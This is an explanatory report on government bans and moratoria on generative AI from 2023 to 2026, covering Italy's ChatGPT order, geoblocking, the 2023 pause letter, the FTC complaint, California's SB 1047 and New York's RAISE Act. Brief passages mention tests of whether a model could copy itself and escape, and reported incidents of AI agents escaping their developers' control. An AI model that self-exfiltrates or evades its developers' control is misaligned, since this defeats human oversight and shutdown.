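# Government moratoria and bans on generative AI outside the European Union, 2023 to 2025

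## What counts as a moratorium on generative AI?

A moratorium on generative AI is a temporary prohibition on building, offering or using software that produces text, images, code or sound in response to a request. It lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Public authorities began to impose such prohibitions within weeks of 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next three years, ministries, privacy regulators, legislatures and school districts prohibited quite different things, but press reports called nearly all of these measures "bans". The word "moratorium" has also been used for different things. The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 would have paused state laws about AI rather than AI models.

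These measures differ mainly in which activity has to stop and who has to act before it can start again. The first difference is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a chatbot is made.

### Training and deployment

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI model that a developer has trained on large amounts of text. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*, described ChatGPT as a conversational interface on top of such a model and said the text came from the internet and private sources. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. Training produces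 a very large file of numbers, and nobody writes the rules of grammar or the facts of geography into the program by hand.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad base of information. Post-training refines the model, often using people's ratings of its answers. The developer then builds a product around the model by adding a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. Deployment makes the finished system available to users. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

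A government can therefore stop deployment on its own territory while training continues in another country. If a developer publishes the weights for download, people can run copies on their own machines, and an order that closes the developer's website won't stop those copies. Training and deployment also overlap. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release and may use their customers' conversations to do it, so a regulator's complaint about training data can result in a live product going offline.

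### What a government can stop, and with what power

Training is legally the hardest activity to suspend. Privacy law governs personal data and telecommunications law governs networks, but few countries had a regulator with a general power to halt a training run. The usual instrument would therefore be a new statute, which would last until a date set in its text or until the legislature repealed it. Drafters of such bills tend to target frontier models, the most capable of their time, and often define them by the amount of computation used in training. A run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is difficult to hide, which helps regulators, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes pre-training as especially sensitive to policies on computing resources and data. In March 2023 an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak called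 for a pause in training of at least six months. A Californian resolution also asked for a pause, but a resolution of that kind does not bind companies.

Forbidding a company to train on certain data is a much narrower step than a moratorium on generative AI, because the company may still train on other data. A country's existing data protection authority, which enforces its law on personal data, can usually take this step through a suspension order, which tells one company to stop a service or practice during an investigation. Brazil's authority issued one to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on 2 July 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. The authority can lift the order itself, or a court can annul it. Authorities often lift an order in exchange for a compliance plan, a set of written commitments from the company.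 Brazil's authority approved Meta's plan and suspended its order on 30 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*.

A government can require approval before release, so that no model may reach the public until an authority has cleared it. China does this through "filing", in which officials assess and list a generative AI service before it opens to the public. India told companies in March 2024 to seek permission for untested models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. A statute, or regulations made under one, gives such a rule a solid legal basis, though a ministry can also try to impose it by notice. Release becomes lawful when the authority clears the particular model or the rule-maker withdraws the whole rule. An approval system without an end date is therefore not, strictly speaking, a moratorium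 on the industry, although it has the same effect on each model awaiting clearance.

Once a product is out, governments can restrict access to it. A regulator may press a company to remove its app from the app stores in one country, usually under data protection or consumer law. People who already have the app can generally keep using it, and the website may stay open. New downloads resume when the regulator is satisfied and the company puts the app back. A telecommunications block is stricter. A ministry, a telecoms regulator or a court orders internet providers to stop carrying traffic to a service, and the company behind the service need not cooperate or even have an office in the country. The company can negotiate, but only the body that gave the order, or a higher court, can lift the block.

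Sometimes a regulator objects to a single feature, such as an image generator inside a chatbot or a setting that feeds users' conversations into training. The same legal powers could be used against the whole service, but the rest of the product stays available. Companies often withdraw a feature themselves after a regulator objects. There may then be no formal order to lift, and the feature returns when the company decides it is safe to bring it back.

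Bans on use by a government's own staff and pupils need the least legal authority because they rest on an employer's instruction. The head of an agency, a central technology office or a school district tells people not to use a tool and may block it on official devices and networks. The same office can withdraw the instruction at any time, unless a legislature has written the ban into a statute. These bans don't affect the rest of the public, and a civil servant under one can generally still use the same chatbot at home on a private phone.

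### Lists of countries that "banned ChatGPT"

Someone who tries to register for ChatGPT in Hong Kong may see an error about an unsupported country. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* explains that the message comes from the company. This is geoblocking, a company's own refusal to serve users in a given country, and popular lists of national bans include many cases of it.

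The Conference Board's *AI Large Language Models Under Fire*, an American business research organisation's overview of the situation as of 8 May 2023, is a typical example. It names seven countries where ChatGPT "has already been banned": Russia, China, North Korea, Cuba, Iran, Syria and Italy. Its itemised version adds Hong Kong. The reasons it gives do not always describe a ban. For Iran, it cites American sanctions, which are not a prohibition by the Iranian government. Under the same heading of "bans or restrictions", it adds ten countries, including Afghanistan, Bhutan, Chad and Yemen, where people could not use ChatGPT because OpenAI had left them off its list of supported countries.

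The 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. It includes Italy, but the seven other places in the itemised version of the 2023 overview are still missing. OpenAI's own refusal would be enough to keep ChatGPT out of those seven, whether or not their governments have banned it. All ten of the additional countries in the overview, from Bhutan to Yemen, are now on the list. The visible change is that OpenAI added them, and this is not evidence that their governments had imposed bans and later lifted them.

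A place's absence from OpenAI's list of supported places shows that the company does not offer the service there, but not whether the government would allow it. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving a place out, and it states on its page for software developers that it publishes no separate list of the places it does not support.

Hong Kong and mainland China differ on this point. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block access from both. *Hong Kong tests its own ChatGPT-style tool as OpenAI plans to block* (Business Standard, 2024) noted that the company had not explained the exclusions. Within days, the South China Morning Post reported, Hong Kong's innovation secretary announced that government departments would use a locally developed equivalent and that the public would eventually get it too. The announcement indicates that the Hong Kong government was not hostile to chatbots, although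 it does not prove that it would have welcomed an American one. Mainland users face a second barrier, because ChatGPT would still have to pass the Chinese filing procedure even if OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries. In Iran's case, if the Conference Board is right about the cause, the US government would have to act first.

Users also face different consequences for evading a state's prohibition, which may be an offence, and evading a geoblock, which breaks a company's terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the account may be blocked or suspended for evading its geoblock. Payment methods from unsupported countries do not work, and customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel.

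### Italy's order of March and April 2023

Italians, too, ran into a geoblock in the spring of 2023, but theirs followed a regulator's order. On 30 March, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes inaccurate, and nothing kept out children under 13. The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban data processing. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself to comply; the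 order did not tell internet providers to block anything. On 11 April the authority set nine terms in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and said it would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. They included a public notice about training data, tools for objecting to the use of one's data and for correcting or erasing errors, a new legal basis for training on users' data, and an age gate. The other two, a plan for real age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, could follow later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had "addressed or clarified" the issues, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI offered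 to erase inaccurate data because it said that correcting it was technically impossible, and it continued to rely on its contract with users for some processing. By then, Compliance Week reported, authorities in France, Spain, Germany and other countries were considering similar action. The investigation ended in November 2024 with a fine of €15 million, partly because, in the Garante's view, OpenAI had never run the information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that fine unlawful because the case should have passed to the Irish regulator once it recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The challenge concerned the fine, and the court did not strike down the 2023 order.

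### The main cases outside the European Union

DeepSeek, which appears three times below, is a Chinese company's chatbot; Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant.

| Place | What the measure stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Access to ChatGPT on the networks and devices of public schools | January 2023 | May 2023 |
| China | Public release of generative AI services that have not gone through the required assessment and filing | 15 August 2023 | No end date; lifts for each service on clearance |
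| India | Release of untested models without government permission | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
| US House of Representatives | Use of Copilot by congressional staff | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| Brazil | Meta's use of personal data from its platforms to train AI | 2 July 2024 | 30 August 2024 |
| Taiwan | Use of DeepSeek in government agencies | January 2025 | No end date set |
| Australia | DeepSeek on federal government devices | February 2025 | No end date set |
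| South Korea | New downloads of the DeepSeek app | February 2025 | April 2025 |

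## Did any government agree to pause the training of more powerful models?

No national government appears to have agreed to a training pause between March 2023, when the idea first drew wide attention, and early December 2026. Officials in Washington and London acknowledged the request but pursued other measures. A California resolution never reached a vote, and a complaint to the US consumer regulator was followed by an investigation but did not lead to a halt. By 2025, campaigners who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 wanted a prohibition with no fixed end date.

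### The letter of March 2023 and the official replies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released an open letter on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, then the company's newest model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every key actor. It said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

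The signatories would have let companies keep selling existing systems such as ChatGPT and doing most kinds of research. During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Policymakers would set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, settle who pays for harm and fund safety research. The Future of Life Institute's staff admitted two days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), that this was far too much for six months. They hoped that a pause would get the competing companies to coordinate and would build the political will for the rest.

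Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, took no position on a moratorium when asked about the letter at a briefing that week. Fox News reported that she mentioned a "comprehensive process" several times and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022. The reporter also raised the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought six months was much too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. She laughed at the reporter's delivery and again mentioned the comprehensive process. Afterwards she referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than a day later.

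A member of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, asked the Foreign Office what plans it had to work through the United Nations Security Council for a six-month pause. The written answer of 17 April, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained no such plan. The Foreign Office agreed that countries should collaborate on AI risk, but said the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". That is a rather narrow reading, since the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

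Paul Scully, a minister in the science department, made the same observation in an answer that UK Parliament published under the same title. He added that people had questioned whether some signatures were real. The institute itself acknowledged that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early. Scully then listed three government measures: a white paper on AI regulation (published the same day as the letter), a central team to monitor future risks, and a new Foundation Model Taskforce. He described the monitoring work as in line with the letter's "calls to action". In effect, the government took up some of the letter's other requests but not the pause.

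Ministers faced little organised pressure to do more. A later UK Parliament petition, *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, collected 145 signatures in six months. The government has to respond only to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures.

### California's AJR 6

The letter got furthest as a legislative text in California, where a member of the state Assembly introduced Assembly Joint Resolution 6 (AJR 6) on 4 May 2023. Under it, the legislature would have urged the federal government to impose an immediate moratorium of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The full text on CalMatters (2023), a news site that tracks Californian bills, shows that the drafters copied most of the preamble from the letter, including the sentences "We agree. That point is now", in which "we" originally meant the signatories.

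The last recorded action was on 11 May, when the Assembly referred the resolution to its committee on privacy and consumer protection. Open States' *AJR 6* (2023) lists no votes, and CalMatters gives its status as "Failed". If the legislature had adopted it, the chief clerk would have sent copies to the president, the vice president, congressional leaders and California's members of Congress, but none of them would have had to act.

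### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 March 2023, a day after the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research non-profit in Washington, filed a complaint about GPT-4 under existing American law with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) noted that CAIDP had announced its plan ten days earlier, so the letter cannot have prompted the complaint, although CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, signed both. The complaint asked the FTC to stop further commercial releases of GPT and to require independent assessments before and after each launch. Unlike the pause the letter called for, these measures would have let OpenAI keep training.

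The FTC enforces the US ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and that it had been released without independent assessment. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In the system card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI's staff wrote that GPT-4 could reinforce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" about marginalised groups. CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had put the product on sale with full knowledge of the risks.

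There was no federal safety standard for language models, so CAIDP relied on the FTC's own guidance that AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound. It also cited the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had endorsed, and a set of guidelines from a 2018 conference of privacy commissioners. CAIDP called the principles and the guidelines "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act. This was probably the weakest part of the argument, because the Act lets the commission consider such policies as evidence but not as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. A company's list of known risks does not prove this by itself.

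In July 2023 the FTC opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information through its chatbot (Associated Press, 2023). *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a note by the law firm FKKS, describes the agency's demand for documents, which concentrated on marketing: what OpenAI had claimed about the accuracy of its products, what it had disclosed about their limits, and what research it had done on consumers' understanding of them. Such a demand requires a company to hand over material but does not affect sales.

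It is unclear whether CAIDP's complaint prompted the investigation, and the FTC appears never to have published an outcome. In October 2024 a second group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* against OpenAI, which by then had several newer models on the market. Italy's response differed partly because its data protection authority could order a halt at the start of its inquiry, whereas the FTC would have had to bring a case first.

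### The arguments over a state-imposed pause

Advocates of a pause argue that a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so each one keeps going even if all of them would rather slow down. In their view, only an outside authority can stop them together. The Future of Life Institute's staff suspected in 2023 that the laboratories privately wanted a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support one if other companies and countries joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, includes both remarks. They are consistent with the advocates' argument, although they commit the speakers to little unless the condition is met.

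In January 2026, members of the House of Lords made a separate argument for acting early. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones objected that ministers regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed (Hansard, 2026). He argued that this cannot work for a system more intelligent than its regulator, because people would already have lost control of it. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited the precedent of Baroness Warnock's committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days.

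Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer calls "pro-Big Tech", rejected the premise in 2023: "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon." Other critics wanted regulation but thought the signatories had given the wrong reason for it. They cared more about misinformation, bias and energy use in existing systems than about machines that might one day outthink people. The institute replied, correctly, that the two concerns are compatible, but a halt to training larger models would do little about the models already in use.

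#### Rivalry with China

American politicians most often object that China would take advantage of a pause. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed freezing the construction of AI data centres. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested calling their bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act" (Reason, *AI Relies on Data Centers*, 2026). In the House of Lords, the Conservative Lord Markham worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would reach superintelligence first if Western countries restricted their own development.

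In 2023, the institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. This argument holds only if the pause ends after six months, and the same staff had conceded that the regulatory work would take longer. A government that kept the pause until its new regulators were ready could not rely on this argument.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This is good evidence that rules and fast growth can coexist, but weaker support for a training pause, because China's filing system holds back public release while letting training continue. Amodei has proposed a compromise, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), in which countries would agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that develop improved versions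 of themselves. Going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", he wrote, "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He ranked such a limit as harder to agree on than shared testing before release or a ban on uses like making biological weapons.

#### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"?

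There was no agreed scale for ranking models by power. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a regulator who wants to stop a training run before it starts needs a measure that is available beforehand. The institute proposed using the total computation in a training run, which it said most researchers considered a good proxy for power. GPT-4 was still an awkward baseline because OpenAI had not published how much computation its training used. AJR 6 repeated the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" without defining it, but later American bills, including California's SB 1047, set thresholds based on computation.

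#### Verification

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords after conversations with colleagues at two British AI institutes that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham compared AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that North Korea built a bomb even though enriching uranium requires huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligent AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He probably overstates how easy it would be to hide the training of current frontier models, given how many chips it requires. The 2023 letter called for tracking such concentrations of computing power. His worry would be more justified if later methods needed much less hardware.

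Supporters responded by citing earlier treaties. Lord Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 per cent of countries have ratified, and a nuclear agreement of the 1980s. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that damage the ozone layer. He said every country signed it within two years, but in fact it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. The protocol still shows that rivals can agree to give up a profitable technology, although the parties had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. Lord Strasburger, another Liberal Democrat, accepted that enforcement would be even harder than agreement but still wanted a moratorium because he saw no other protection.

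The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after researchers had voluntarily halted some of that work. Because the halt was voluntary, Asilomar is a much better precedent for what the signatories asked of laboratories than for a moratorium that a state imposes on unwilling companies.

#### Lost benefits

Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, thought that moratoria would not work. He pointed to what AI had already done for the study of proteins and expected similar help with disease and new sources of energy. Earlier in the debate, Lord Tarassenko had distinguished narrow AI from general models. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind the protein results, is narrow AI for one application, so a pause on the largest general models need not affect it. The 2023 signatories had likewise excluded most AI research from their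 proposed pause and promised an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. A short pause on those terms would do little harm, but a longer one would do more, and some of the benefits it delays may depend on the models it forbids.

### What governments did instead

Six months after the letter, the laboratories had not paused training. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. It reported that, instead of a pause, the White House had collected voluntary safety commitments from technology companies and the British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI for 1 and 2 November 2023. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the American commitments "not nearly up to the task" and put his hopes in the summit. He also argued that China's approval process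 for chatbots proved that a government can slow the release of AI if it wants to.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model above a set amount of computation, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train. Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. In June 2026 he partly reversed course with an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as a "more cautious, custodial stance", though both directives also seek faster adoption of advanced AI.

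Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce grew into a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. It had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, according to the government. Companies give it access voluntarily, and Lord Clement-Jones complained that its powers are only advisory. It also coordinates a network of countries, ten by the government's count, that work on evaluation methods. Such institutes can find a problem in a model and persuade its developer to fix it, but they cannot order the developer to stop training.

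AI companies made voluntary commitments again on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence" only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The headline of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called the accord "morally binding".

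### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed. Unlike the pause proposed in the earlier letter, the prohibition has no six-month term and isn't defined by comparison with GPT-4. It covers fewer systems, since a company could train well beyond GPT-4 without attempting superintelligence, but it could last indefinitely.

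On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked the British government what plans it had for an international moratorium. About half of the speakers in the debate favoured one. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Trump would neither regulate AI development nor help others to do so. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, did not use the word "moratorium". In her speech, reproduced alone in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she defended regulating most AI at the point of use, praised the AI Security Institute and declined to speculate about legislation. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and deploying AI. In *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey (2026) convincingly interpreted her reply as a dismissal.

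On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a binding proposal in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. They also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

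*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a moratorium on all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which is the sponsors' answer to the objection about China. They define superintelligence as a system that can, or could after easy modification, either match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition brings back the measurement problem of 2023,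 since a developer may not know until after training whether a model meets it.

Later that month, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said publicly that development should slow down, and Trump attributed such warnings to unnamed "negative forces". By contrast, the signatories of the 2023 letter had expected that governments might need to step in if laboratories refused to stop. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that Congress was too divided to act and that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

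Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The speech changed no law. His bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

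## What became of American bills to bar the release of unsafe models?

Most American attempts to restrain AI developers have been narrower than the halt that Sanders and Casar propose. They would bar a developer from training or releasing a model unless it meets a safety test. In a licensing system, an official applies the test in advance. Under the other approach, which resembles negligence law, the company judges its own model and answers in court if it judged badly. Congress discussed licensing in 2023 but never voted on it. The legislatures of California and New York took the negligence approach and passed bans on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed his state's bill in 2024, and New York's governor signed hers in 2025 only after legislators agreed to delete the ban.

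### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI models above a certain level of capability. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's computers, and for audits by independent experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

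The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that developed general-purpose models like GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework, a short outline, did not say how dangerous a model had to be before the body could refuse a licence, or how quickly the body had to decide.

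The two senators appear never to have turned the licensing part into a bill that a committee could vote on. Senate leaders instead held closed forums on AI, and the resulting policy roadmap, released in May 2024, did not propose a licensing agency. Critics also suspected that licences would protect the companies that could afford the paperwork, including OpenAI. Altman, the idea's best-known advocate, then turned against it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for the United States.

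### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the first version would have required developers to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), does not contain the phrase.

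The final bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications) and cost more than $100 million. It also regulated the operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster would take nearly twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and real training runs are considerably slower. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

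A developer could start training without permission once it had met several conditions. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and write a safety protocol that set out how it would test for danger and when it would shut the model down. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer did not control them. Cluster operators also had to be able to shut down a customer's training run promptly.

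The bill barred developers from offering a model to the public or to customers if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers could not use such a model themselves either, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Damage on that scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision, and if a person would have committed a serious crime by doing the same thing. A model's help did not count if an ordinary person could find it elsewhere.

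Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. If a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sued for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, which might have kept a model off the market. From 2026, developers would have needed a yearly independent audit.

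#### The arguments and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A legal duty would add little burden for companies that meant to keep those commitments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, supported the bill. After late amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from Congress.

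Much of the opposition came from people who publish model weights for download. The bill asked developers to consider modified copies before release, but these publishers can't know what strangers will do with a model. Limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control only partly met this objection, because the bar on release still applied to the decision to publish. Opponents also complained that nobody could say in advance what made a risk "unreasonable". Manufacturers of cars and medical devices face the same uncertainty, as does anyone subject to negligence law, but they have decades of court decisions and technical standards to guide them, while AI developers had very few.

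The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He added that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

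Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was rejecting this bill rather than regulation in general. His objection to the size threshold looks sound in hindsight. His complaint that the bill ignored the settings in which a model is used is less convincing, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether its owner sells it to hospitals or to advertisers. A bill that also covered small models would have burdened many more of the companies that were already asking him for a veto.

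A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the lack of such a ban and recommended New York's RAISE Act as a better template.

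### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Its central rule was that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, involving a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention.

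The bill used the same threshold as California's SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, but was simpler. It had no shutdown requirement and imposed no conditions before training. Developers had to write a safety protocol, install safeguards and record their test results before deployment. The attorney general could seek an injunction or fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations.

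Under the New York bill, a developer was responsible for harm another person did with its model only if that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's own activities and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm. Even so, the AI Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. It expected the bill to hold back open-source development and predicted that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York rather than make them safer.

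Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. City & State (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. Legislators at first refused such a complete rewrite but eventually won some additions. WAMC (2025) reported that Hochul agreed to industry lobbyists' request to remove the ban on deploying unsafe models. She signed the act on 19 December 2025.

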